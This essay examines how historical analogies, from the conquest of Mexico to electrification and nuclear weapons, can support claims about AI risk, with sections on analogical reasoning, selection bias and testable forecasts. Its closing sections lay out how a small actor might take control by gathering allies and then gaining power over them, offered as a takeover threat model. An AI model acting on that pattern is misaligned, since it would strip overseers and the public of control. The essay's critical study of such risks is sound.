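# Civilisational Analogies for AI Risk: What They Can and Cannot Support

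## What civilisational analogies for AI are and who uses them

A civilisational analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) is a comparison between the arrival of advanced AI and a change that happened to a whole society, epoch or species. Writers have compared it with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, the rise of humans over the other great apes, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, the electrification of industry, the politics of states that depend on oil revenue, and the fall of Rome. They mostly use conquest, apes and oil in warnings. They use electricity in reassurances, the two revolutions in growth forecasts, and Rome in arguments about how fragile complex societies are.

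Two of these comparisons point in nearly opposite directions. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) treats the fall of the Aztec empire to Hernán Cortés as a precedent for a small party with modest advantages taking over a much larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity. Factories got little out of their early attempts to electrify, according to a discussion from the publisher O'Reilly.

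Someone who starts from the Aztecs expects that a takeover could be quick and that the losing side could look far stronger until near the end, while someone who starts from the factories expects a long period of fitting the technology in, with people in charge throughout. Both expectations come from the history alone, without any claim about how an AI system works, what it can do or who can switch it off. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was no historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, divide their thesis into a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Readers can check the description against existing systems, but they have to wait to check the prediction.

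The source of an analogy is the historical episode it draws on, and the target is the AI case it is applied to. The mapping lists which item in the source corresponds to which item in the target. Below is one mapping for the conquest of Mexico. The left side gives Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521.

| Source: the conquest of Mexico | Target: advanced AI |
|---|---|
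| Cortés and about 1,000 Spanish troops | An AI system, or many copies of it, with few resources at the start |
| The Aztec state, with 80,000 to 300,000 warriors | Governments, companies and armies under human control |
| 16 cannons and 13 boats | Better weapons, software or planning |
| 80,000 to 200,000 allied native warriors | People and states that side with the AI for reasons of their own |
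| Spain's later betrayal of those allies | Loss of control by the people who had helped |
| Smallpox, which killed many on all sides | No obvious counterpart |

The right-hand column is open to dispute. A reader could replace the AI in the top row with a company or government that has sole command of advanced AI, and the analogy would then be a warning about a human coup. The bottom row also matters, because the more of the conquest one attributes to disease, the less of it carries over to AI.

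### Misalignment, takeover and the missing precedent

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from the ones its makers or users intended. Iskander Rehman's Engelsberg Ideas essay *Making sense of the AI revolution* illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food and his daughter. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which holds, according to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), that losing control of superhuman AI is the default outcome of building it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such claims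 rest on a picture of AI as something like a separate species.

An AI takeover happens when humans lose control of society's main decisions to AI systems, whether or not anyone dies. They could lose it in an open struggle, as in Mexico, or by delegating one decision after another for convenience until nobody can reverse the process.

People have often lost control of their societies to other people, but no society has yet lost control to machines it built. Each historical case therefore has only some of the relevant features. The Spaniards had aims of their own, but the Aztecs had not built them and could not inspect their minds. Engineers built the electric motor, but it has no aims. Anyone who wants a precedent has to choose which features to keep, and that choice strongly influences what they conclude about AI.

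Masoud Makrehchi (2025) finds the historical record reassuring in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. He compares AI to nuclear technology (irreversible, global risk), to the Industrial Revolution (reorganised labour and higher productivity), and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones (continuity with earlier digital technology). He then lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed them all and that none was a true singularity, meaning a break after which familiar laws and institutions stop working.

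Makrehchi's list includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, animals, people and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492. He says evolving states and markets absorbed its "massive demographic shifts". This is a fair description of Spain's experience, but the Aztec state ceased to exist. Whether "society" has always coped depends on which society one asks about, and for AI takeover the relevant one is the society that might lose.

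Makrehchi does not rest his case on the list alone. He expects AI to be governable in its typical effects while its extreme risks might not be, and he proposes five tests of whether it has left the ordinary pattern:

- whether simple scaling models, which predict a system's performance from the resources that go into it, continue to forecast well;
- whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
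- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight;
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, or change overwhelms them within months.

The tests usefully examine AI instead of the past, but only the last has anything like a number, so two observers could score the same year differently. His adoption figures are similarly loose. He says personal computers had reached about 10% of the world's population by the mid-1990s, the internet about 50% by 2018 and smartphones over 60% by 2020, but for generative AI he gives "hundreds of millions" of users within one to two years. That is very fast, but it is a head count while the other figures are percentages, and it shows little about how far people have reorganised their work around the technology.

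### What surveys of AI analogies have found

People use many analogies for AI, and few of them are civilisational. Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI), collects 55 analogies from expert, policy and public debate and sorts them into five groups. The groups cover what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien), how it works (an agent, an optimisation process, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal, a slave, a successor), what they use it for (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity) and its side effects (a pollutant, a usurper of human decisions, a revolution on the scale of the agricultural and industrial ones).

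Only a few of the 55 are civilisational in the sense above. The list includes no conquests or fallen empires. Oil appears in the review as a metaphor for data, with no mention of what oil revenue does to a state. Maas calls his list non-exhaustive, so these gaps are weak evidence, but they suggest that in 2023 the darker historical comparisons circulated mainly among people who already worried about long-run AI risk.

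Maas also describes five points at which analogies enter policy. They can influence what people invent. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison of man and machine, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Analogies also affect which scholars take up a subject; for instance, the likeness between software code and legal text drew in lawyers. They influence which issues reach the regulatory agenda, and then which options officials see. If AI is a "product", product-safety law seems the natural law to apply, and officials overlook risks that arise during development. Finally, people use analogies in legislatures and courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators have described the systems as collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders have answered that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every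 possible measurement of a picture, which would make copying a poor description.

Most of the evidence on how strongly metaphors affect policy comes from case histories, where it is hard to tell whether a metaphor moved policy or officials picked it to suit a policy they already wanted. For example, the US military describes "cyberspace" as a domain of war, alongside land, sea, air and space. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises Maas as holding that this language helped justify the creation of US Cyber Command, but officials may have adopted the language because they already wanted the command. The review's best-controlled evidence comes from a 2011 study of attitudes to crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used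 in public health. A smaller majority of the virus group still favoured law and order, which suggests that a metaphor changes some people's opinions but not most.

Maas holds that an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems right for a label that decides which statute covers a chatbot. It does not apply to how Kokotajlo or Narayanan and Kapoor use history, because expectations about how fast AI will change society, or who will be in charge afterwards, can turn out false.

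Kevin Kohler examined fewer cases in more depth in "Analysis of key AI analogies", which GreaterWrong's *Analogy* index dates to 29 June 2024. He listed what AI has in common with aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex and nuclear fission, and how it differs from each. He concludes that no precedent comes close to matching AI across the fifty or more features that matter for governing it. He also reports that the experts he has worked with base their thinking on wildly different analogies, which is believable, though it is his impression rather than a survey result.

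The differences are the most useful part of Kohler's essay. Aliens would not depend on human society, whereas AI runs on human infrastructure, learns from human culture and has parameters that engineers can read and edit (if not yet interpret). The best analogy can also depend on the question. Electricity resembles AI in its business model, since factories stopped generating their own power and bought it from central suppliers, much as companies now rent computing from the cloud. The resemblance fails for jobs, because electrification mostly swapped one artificial source of power for another. Kohler finds the First Industrial Revolution, in which many labourers lost their work, a better fit for labour turnover and unrest.

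### Whole societies and single technologies

Kohler's seven cases mix two kinds of comparison that are worth keeping apart. An analogy to a single technology compares AI with an artefact and the rules people made for it, usually to ask how to govern AI. An analogy to a whole society compares AI with a change in who held power, how fast an economy grew or what a population lost. Electricity can serve as either, since it is a regulated utility and also reorganised industry over decades. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Rehman quotes in Engelsberg Ideas, uses both kinds when he says AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon.

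Nuclear weapons are the most thoroughly studied analogy to a single technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them by the problem they address.

Several analogies concern the 1940s, when scientists knew a nuclear bomb was possible before anyone had one. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, inferred from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime security would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader, so developers who had put off safety work until the end would have little time for it. Other authors study the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues infer that AI proposals that lock in one country's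 lead will look just as unfair to its rivals.

The scholars in Hatz's review tend to agree that international AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses across the entire economy. Some still borrow from arms race theory. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from seeking dominance because the others could attack its critical AI infrastructure.

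Many authors consider an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most stress its limits: software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, and no event has united governments as Hiroshima did. Several therefore favour controlling advanced chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers, much as the nuclear regime controls fissile material. But chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and a trained model can spread once its weights, the numbers that make it up, leak. The most optimistic works concern domestic safety rules, such as requiring an operator to show in advance that its risks fall below a set threshold.

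The history behind even a familiar analogy can be doubtful. Kohler recounts the popular story that the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy kept results about graphite from the Germans, who then crippled their programme by choosing heavy water. A later history based on German records found that the army's weapons office had received instructions for making graphite pure enough, and chose heavy water mainly for economic reasons. Anyone who cites the story to argue for secrecy in AI research is assuming that secrecy led the Germans to choose heavy water, which it may not have done.

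Critics of the nuclear analogy usually point to differences between the two technologies. Perhaps the deepest, which Rehman names, is that nuclear technology has no equivalent of the alignment problem, because a warhead has no goals that might diverge from its owner's. Writers who fear an AI takeover therefore need analogies that involve another party with its own goals, such as conquests or the displacement of one species by another.

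Hatz answers the critics by arguing that much of the literature does not depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, warns about what failed, and makes ambitious proposals discussable because serious people once made equally ambitious ones. This is a good reason to read nuclear history but a weaker reason to draw conclusions from it, because none of these uses makes any particular outcome for AI more likely. Hatz's selection rules also favour the analogy somewhat. She excluded works that discussed it without engaging a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendation for AI, so some sceptics were probably not counted. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work she reviews, concede a further problem that better selection would not fix. They studied a single case, the attempts at international control after 1945, and nobody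 can tell from one case which of its many features produced the result.

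## How an analogy supports a claim, and what makes the claim testable

Philosophers have worked for a long time on what one case can tell us about another, mostly with examples from science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of the argument, where S is the source and T the target:

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
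2. S has some further feature Q.
3. So T also has Q, or a similar feature Q*.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might carry life as well.

John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the features we know both cases share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target might also have, though we do not yet know. Q comes from the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to infer. In the comparison of AI with the conquest of Mexico, the positive analogy might include a newcomer with better techniques than the incumbent.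 The negative analogy includes smallpox and the fact that the Aztecs did not create the Spaniards. The neutral analogy includes whether a misaligned AI system would find human allies, and also the conclusion that the incumbents lose control.

Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) arranges an analogy in two columns, one for the source case and one for the target. Horizontal relations connect a feature of the source to its counterpart in the target. Vertical relations connect features within the same case, and Hesse required them to be causal. Matching Cortés to an AI system and the Aztec state to human governments gives only horizontal relations and doesn't explain why the Aztec state fell. An argument about AI also needs a linking mechanism, which is the causal relation in the source that must also hold in the target for the conclusion to follow.

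Counting similarities is a poor substitute for identifying a mechanism. The count depends on how finely one divides the properties, and whoever lists them usually wants the argument to succeed or fail. This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, the chance that they agree in a further one is 0.9. Many similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but the shared structure doesn't justify inferring anything similar about congruent line segments.

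A similarity can count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than ancient Mars was, so it resembles Antarctica more closely. But cold hinders life, which makes ancient Mars the better candidate. Likewise, Kohler's conclusion that no precedent comes close to matching AI across fifty or more features is weaker evidence against using precedents than it seems, because a precedent only has to match AI on the features that produced the outcome.

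### Worth investigating, or probable to some degree

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, starts from the vertical relations. In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), he restates two requirements from his earlier book, *By Parallel Reasoning*. The first, prior association, requires a clearly stated causal, logical or explanatory relation in the source between the known similarities and Q. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that we have no compelling reason to deny that the same relation could extend to the target.

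To apply these, we identify the critical factors, which are the features of the source that are essential to the stated relation. The argument passes if we know that the target shares at least one of them and do not know that it lacks any. Hesse had a similar rule, and her example of a failure was heat. Heat flows from hot regions to cold ones much as a fluid flows, and physicists found the comparison useful until they discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so heat was now known to lack a critical factor.

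If an argument passes, its conclusion is worth investigating. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metals. He knew that pointed rods attracted the electrical fluid, but not whether they attracted lightning. He had a strong correlation but no causal theory connecting the twelve properties to attraction by pointed rods, and he ended by calling for the experiment.

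Bartha distinguishes showing that a conclusion is worth investigating from the stronger result that it is probable to some degree. The first is a pass/fail judgment that separates an idea from mere possibilities without assigning it a probability. Showing that AI takeover deserves study does not show whether its probability is 20% or 0.2%. Writers on both sides of the AI debate easily move from the first result to the second, because "history shows this can happen" sounds like a reason to expect it.

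The test in *By Parallel Reasoning* is easy to pass, since one shared critical factor is enough when nobody knows of a critical difference. Easwaran writes in his review that this worried him for much of the book, but an argument about used cars mostly reassured him. If a buyer has not ruled out a car she knows to be a red 2006 Toyota Prius, she has no grounds for ruling out a second car she knows only to be a red Toyota, because for all she knows it is just as good. She should keep looking into both, but the second car's colour is not enough reason to buy it.

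The used-car case also shows that the test is easier to pass when less is known, because a buyer who knows little about the second car has few reasons to reject the analogy. We know very little about future AI systems, so almost any historical analogy with a stated mechanism will pass. That would be a serious fault in a test of what to believe, but it is tolerable in a test of what to investigate, provided that someone then investigates. Scientists did investigate Mars. They found that it lacks the atmosphere and liquid water that life on Earth needs, which weakened Reid's argument, and then that it had both several billion years ago, which partly revived it. The argument might also be weaker if life on Earth began in tidal pools, because Mars's moons are too small to raise tides.

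### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for general requirements that a good analogy must meet. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he discusses analogies that looked good but failed. Dark depressions on the moon resemble seas, lines on Mars resembled canals, and light behaves like a wave, which led physicists to posit an ether to carry it. Requiring a causal connection would not have caught these errors, because water does cause seas and a medium does carry sound. Philosophers respond to such failures by adding conditions, and Norton expects this to continue without end.

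Norton holds that each good analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. When Galileo saw points of light appear on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, he compared them to mountain tops at dawn and inferred that the moon has mountains. On Norton's reading, this inference rested on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both bodies. The comparison with the Earth added little, and Galileo could equally have compared the moon to a face turning towards a lantern.

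People should therefore assess an analogy by investigating the fact it depends on, as engineers and physicists do. The Reynolds analogy holds that a fluid moving through a pipe loses heat and momentum by the same mechanism. Engineers tested this by measurement and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. The model predicted quite well which heavy nuclei were prone to split, but predicted their energy levels badly. The same analogy can therefore be sound for one conclusion and unsound for another, as Kohler found with electricity.

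Bartha accepts that no universal logic of analogy exists, but he thinks Norton puts the fact of analogy at the wrong point in the inquiry. Researchers often don't know this fact when they begin, and they use the analogy to look for it. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might give off light as a tuning fork gives off sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. Bartha thinks they were right to look, even though the idea was wrong. Archaeologists are in a similar position when they interpret ancient European cave art by comparing it with the shamanistic images of the San people of southern Africa, since they have no general law about what such images mean.

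In *Author's responses*, Norton (2021) agrees with nearly all of this as an account of how scientists work, but says he was asking only what makes an inference good. If the fact of analogy is false, as it was for the tuning fork, the inference was a fallacy even when it looked sensible.

Norton is probably right about what would justify a belief, but his standard is hard to apply to the future. People disagree about whether a regularity about human societies also covers AI systems, and on his view nobody can say that an argument from conquest or electrification was a good one until they know whether it does. Bartha's requirements can be applied today, but they show only which analogies are worth pursuing. A sensible policy is to use them for that purpose, and to ask anyone who attaches a probability to the conclusion for the fact Norton requires, or at least some evidence of it.

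### How far one episode can move an estimate

Some invented numbers give a sense of the size of the effect. Let H be the claim that the less capable society usually loses control when it meets a more capable one. A reader gives H a probability of 0.5 before looking at any history. She assumes that such meetings end badly for the less capable side in 70% of episodes if H is true, and in 50% if H is false. Her chance of a bad outcome in any one episode is then

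0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.600.

She draws one episode at random from a complete list, and it ended badly. The likelihood ratio compares how strongly the two hypotheses predicted that result, and here it is 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4. Her odds on H rise from 1:1 to 1.4:1, which is a probability of 1.4 / 2.4, or about 0.58. For the next episode, the chance of a bad outcome becomes

0.583 × 0.70 + 0.417 × 0.50 = 0.617.

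AI may not belong on the list at all. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the regularity applies to AI, and that if it does not, the episode does not change her estimate for AI. Her estimate then rises by 0.3 × 1.7, or about half a percentage point.

This result depends partly on the numbers chosen. If H implied a bad outcome in 95% of episodes and its denial implied one in only 20%, a single random episode would raise the probability of H to 0.83 and the estimate for AI by about seven points. But people who disagree about AI rarely hold views of history that far apart. With the original numbers, even complete certainty about H would raise the chance of a bad outcome only to 0.70, and the estimate for AI by three points.

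Half a point may also be too much for most readers, because they had already heard of the Aztecs. In the Bayesian account of evidence, beliefs are probabilities that change with new information, so a fact someone already knew cannot raise their confidence a second time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one reason it is hard for analogies to confirm anything. One possible reply is that an analogy helps to set the starting probability of a new hypothesis. It can stop people from treating AI takeover as too silly to consider, which is again Bartha's weaker result.

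The step with the 30% resembles an argument in physics. Nobody can observe the faint radiation that theory predicts from black holes, so some physicists study fluids that obey similar equations. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti et al., 2016) shows that results from the fluid can support a claim about black holes if some shared condition makes both models more likely to be accurate and has a probability other than 0 or 1. Here the 30% is the probability of the shared condition, and if it were zero, no amount of historical evidence could support a claim about AI.

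*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) finds a kind of circularity in the physicists' argument, which relies on a uniformity between systems we can reach and systems we cannot, when the reliability of that uniformity is what is in doubt. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) answers that an argument can assume some uniformity and still lend support, because the assumption need only make the result slightly more likely than it would otherwise be. Both points seem right, and together they fit the half a percentage point quite well, since it represents a small amount of support.

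A hundred more conquests would therefore make the reader much more confident in H but would not change the 30% much. Widely varied cases would help, because a regularity that holds among apes, empires and firms is more likely to extend to something new. But the 30% has to come mostly from facts about AI systems and the people who run them.

### Cases chosen because of how they ended

The reader in the example drew her episode at random, but people who write warnings tend to search for an episode that ended badly. Suppose a writer has twenty candidates and picks one because it was a disaster. The reader then learns only that at least one of the twenty ended badly. The probability of that is 1 − 0.30²⁰ if H is true and 1 − 0.50²⁰ if H is false. Both are nearly 1, so the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 by only about one part in a million, and the probability of H stays at about 0.5.

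This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases are chosen, or survive to be examined, for reasons tied to their outcomes. The writer can still learn from a disaster how the losers lost control and whether they had any warning, but the story gives almost no information about how often such disasters happen.

A count of the bad outcomes in all twenty cases would provide a good deal of evidence about H. It is the most important number, and a writer who describes one disaster in detail leaves it out. With the same invented percentages, fourteen bad outcomes out of twenty give a ratio of about 5.2 and raise the probability of H to 0.84, while ten out of twenty give a ratio of 0.17 and lower it to 0.15.

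Those calculations also assume that the episodes are independent. Two independent bad episodes, drawn at random, give a ratio of 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. If the second happened only because the victors had copied the first, or because the same epidemic had struck both places, the two together provide little more evidence than one episode would.

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes examined three well-known and highly regarded political science studies that had chosen cases by their outcomes. She tested each argument again on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three. The working-paper version of her article describes the habit of trying to understand revolutions by picking a few and studying them. This shows what revolutions have in common, but not whether countries that had no revolution had the same things.

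Reassuring histories, such as Makrehchi's list of absorbed upheavals, have the same weakness. Only people in a surviving society can compile such a list, and they would naturally fill it with changes their society survived. We would expect such a list to exist whether transitions of this kind were usually safe or had only been survivable so far for the societies that remain.

Researchers can partly fix this by choosing cases by rule before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every first contact between two states in a given region and century. The choice of rule is still open to argument. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that discussions of the problem can get stuck on which frame of comparison is appropriate. For AI takeover, the frame might be every meeting of unequal societies, or only those in which the weaker side had built the stronger,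 which would be closer to the AI case but has no historical examples.

### Five uses of an analogy

People who argue about whether an analogy is "valid" often have different uses of it in mind. The grading below sorts these uses by what the writer claims, and so by what the reader may demand. It borrows from Bartha and Norton but differs from both.

| Use | What the writer claims | What it requires |
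|---|---|---|
| Illustration | This is what the idea would look like | A story that fits the idea, even a fictional one |
| Suggested question | This is worth checking for AI | A stated mechanism in the source, and no known difference that blocks it |
| Existence proof | Something people call impossible has happened | A real claim of impossibility, and one well-documented case that falls under it |
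| Mechanism claim | The cause that operated there operates in AI too | Evidence for the cause in the source, and separate evidence that its conditions hold in AI |
| Dated forecast | This will happen by a given date | A mechanism or a fair count of cases, plus a measure, a deadline and a result that would count against it |

A writer uses an analogy heuristically when it serves to illustrate an idea or suggest a question, without claiming that it makes any answer more probable. King Midas is an acceptable illustration of misalignment even though he never existed. Most of the uses that Hatz defends in the nuclear literature are heuristic.

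An existence proof is a single past case which shows that something said to be impossible has happened. It is the only use of an analogy that isn't weakened by selecting cases to fit the argument. If someone says that a small force can never bring down a large state, one counterexample refutes them, even if the writer went looking for it. However, the case may prove less than it first appears to. Cortés's native allies far outnumbered his Spanish troops, so his victory does not show that 1,000 people can conquer an empire by themselves. An existence proof is also useful only against a claim of impossibility. Sceptics of AI takeover more often say that it is unlikely, and a single case is weak evidence against that.

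Most of the serious disagreement is about the mechanism claim, which needs two kinds of evidence. Historians can supply evidence that a cause operated in the past. Evidence that its conditions hold in AI has to come from people who study AI systems, the companies that build them and the governments that oversee them. An author who is an expert in one of these fields will often treat the other half of the claim as obvious.

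A forecast is testable if it says what we should observe, by when, and what observation would count against it. "AI will spread slowly, like electricity" is not yet testable. An invented version that is testable would be, "By the end of 2030, fewer than a fifth of large manufacturers will have reorganised their main production process around AI, according to a survey that defines reorganisation in advance." If the survey finds two fifths, the forecast has failed. Researchers can score such forecasts, and some have measured how accurate forecasts from analogies tend to be.

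Investor Marc Andreessen has complained that arguments for existential risk from AI lack testable hypotheses, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how several public figures reason about AI risk. He has a point, but the claim that societies always adapt is also hard to test, because it sets no deadline for adapting. The study also describes computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that an existential risk allows no second chance, so a historical pattern of mistakes and recoveries does not apply to it. If he is right, we can't test claims about existential risk by waiting for the final outcome.

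But a takeover would have earlier stages, and the writer can make predictions about those. A writer who thinks that people will hand over control for convenience could predict, for example, that by a certain year officials will no longer be able to reverse a given share of some class of decisions. If officials can still reverse nearly all of them by then, the mechanism is weaker than the writer thought.

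### Seven tests

The following seven questions apply to both warnings and reassurances. A mechanism claim has to pass all seven, and so does a forecast that relies on a mechanism, but an illustration does not have to pass them.

1. Does the writer name the mechanism? "The more capable side wins" describes a pattern. "The more capable side wins because it can offer each local faction an advantage over the others" names a cause, and one can look for it.

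2. Do historians accept that mechanism? The version of an episode that circulates in AI debates may be decades old or come from a single book. The popular story about graphite and the German nuclear programme does badly here.

3. Do the conditions of the mechanism hold in AI? *RiskLens* (2026), a study of how people use past AI incidents to assess new products, concludes that an old incident is useful only with an account of why the same failure could arise in the new setting. It suggests asking which circumstances enabled the failure, whether they are present now, and what would prevent a repeat. Those incidents are far smaller than the fall of a state, but the questions carry over without much change.

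4. Which differences would block it? Most differences are harmless. It hardly matters that AI systems do not sail ships. It matters a great deal if operators can shut a system down, since no Aztec could do the equivalent to Cortés. The useful differences are those that remove a critical factor, and a critic of the analogy will usually find them faster than its author.

5. How did the writer choose the cases, and are they independent? A writer who began with the outcome has an existence proof at most. Five cases that share a cause, an empire or an epidemic should count for fewer than five.

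6. What would count against the claim? If quick success for AI would confirm it, and slow progress would merely show that the danger lies further off, then the claim does not yet forbid anything.

7. Does the claim survive if one deletes the analogy? The logic behind this test goes back to Aristotle's treatment of arguments from example. If we already know a general rule, and know that the target falls under it, we can derive the conclusion without mentioning the source at all. Soares's argument about AI systems that care nothing for people is of this kind. It contains no history, so a reader can assess it by asking whether such systems are likely and how powerful they would be, and the conquest of Mexico could only illustrate it. A writer who says that AI will take decades to change industry because electricity did, and offers no other reason, has nothing left after the deletion. The electricity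 case then carries the whole argument, and the other six tests apply to it in full.

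## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century

Kokotajlo wrote his post on the conquistadors to answer an argument about how powerful an AI system would have to be to take over the world. In his paraphrase, one actor can do so only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined, so it must either start out as something like a major state or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. He said he had heard versions of this from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who both write about AI risk. He calls a related version "the China argument": China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI system would have to be far more capable than the most powerful human.

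Because the claim rules something out, a counterexample is the right way to challenge it. Kokotajlo did not need to show that such takeovers are common, and he concluded only that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think.

### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered Tenochtitlan, the empire's island capital of over 200,000 people, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. His expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his own force. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala.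 They returned with a huge native army, and the city fell in August 1521.

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war and agreed to meet the newcomers, who said they came in peace. Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, took him hostage and later murdered him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet rulers.

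The third, less familiar case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody could trade there without Portuguese consent. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks these men succeeded despite four handicaps:

- They had a minuscule share of the world's resources. By his estimate Cortés landed with about a thousandth of the troops of Tenochtitlan, and neither Spain nor Portugal put its full strength behind any of the three.
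- Their technology and their strategic and diplomatic skill were better than their opponents', but not by much.
- They knew little at the start. Cortés had heard rumours of a wealthy empire and learned the rest on the way.
- They fought among themselves. Pizarro's men had a civil war in the middle of conquering Peru, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a rival Portuguese commander.

He attributes their success to technology combined with what he calls cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors, who knew the country far better, would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. In his view, they would have lacked the necessary experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing African ports, and Pizarro presumably knew what Cortés had done. The conquistadors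 could therefore judge which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate, whereas the local rulers had never met anyone like them.

The thought experiment is only an intuition, and the claim about technology is disputable. A reader quoted to Kokotajlo a military historian who puts native American armies thousands of years behind those of the Old World. In the historian's view, guns mattered less than horses, steel, pikes and disciplined formations, and a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. If that is right, the second handicap mostly disappears in America. Kokotajlo saw no strong conflict with his own view, since he also ranks technology first, but his lesson for AI depends on the technological gap having been modest.

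The Portuguese also had an advantage at sea, because few ships in the Indian Ocean could fight theirs. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso also won many battles on land, so ships cannot be the whole explanation. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman denies that Europeans of this period had a general military superiority, and argues that they got a foothold in Asia partly because the great land empires cared little about the sea and the Europeans deferred to them on land. If Sharman is right, Afonso took something the large powers hardly wanted, which is a weaker precedent for taking over the powers themselves.

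### The allies at Tenochtitlan

Cortés's native allies eventually outnumbered his Spaniards by roughly a hundred to one. Even Tetzcoco, one of the three allied cities that ruled the Aztec empire, split, and part of it fought for him. According to a Publishers Weekly review, Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* argues that native groups pursued their own political aims throughout and that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between them. The book rejects the older story in which a few exceptional Europeans overwhelmed a bewildered people. A Times Higher Education review, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, complains that Restall sometimes attacks straw men and that earlier revisionists had already made much of his case. The second complaint is reassuring here, because it means that other historians also recognised the importance of native politics.

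By the final assault, Cortés's side may have been about as strong as the Aztec side, or stronger, if we count everyone who fought beside him, so the battle does not show a weak coalition beating a strong one. The surprising part is that the Spaniards, a tiny minority of the winning coalition, ended up ruling the Aztecs and later their own allies. The case still refutes the claim Kokotajlo was answering, that to take control an actor must begin with more power than everyone else combined, at least within a region. It supports the view that a small actor can end up in control if others lend it their strength for long enough and it then gains power over them.

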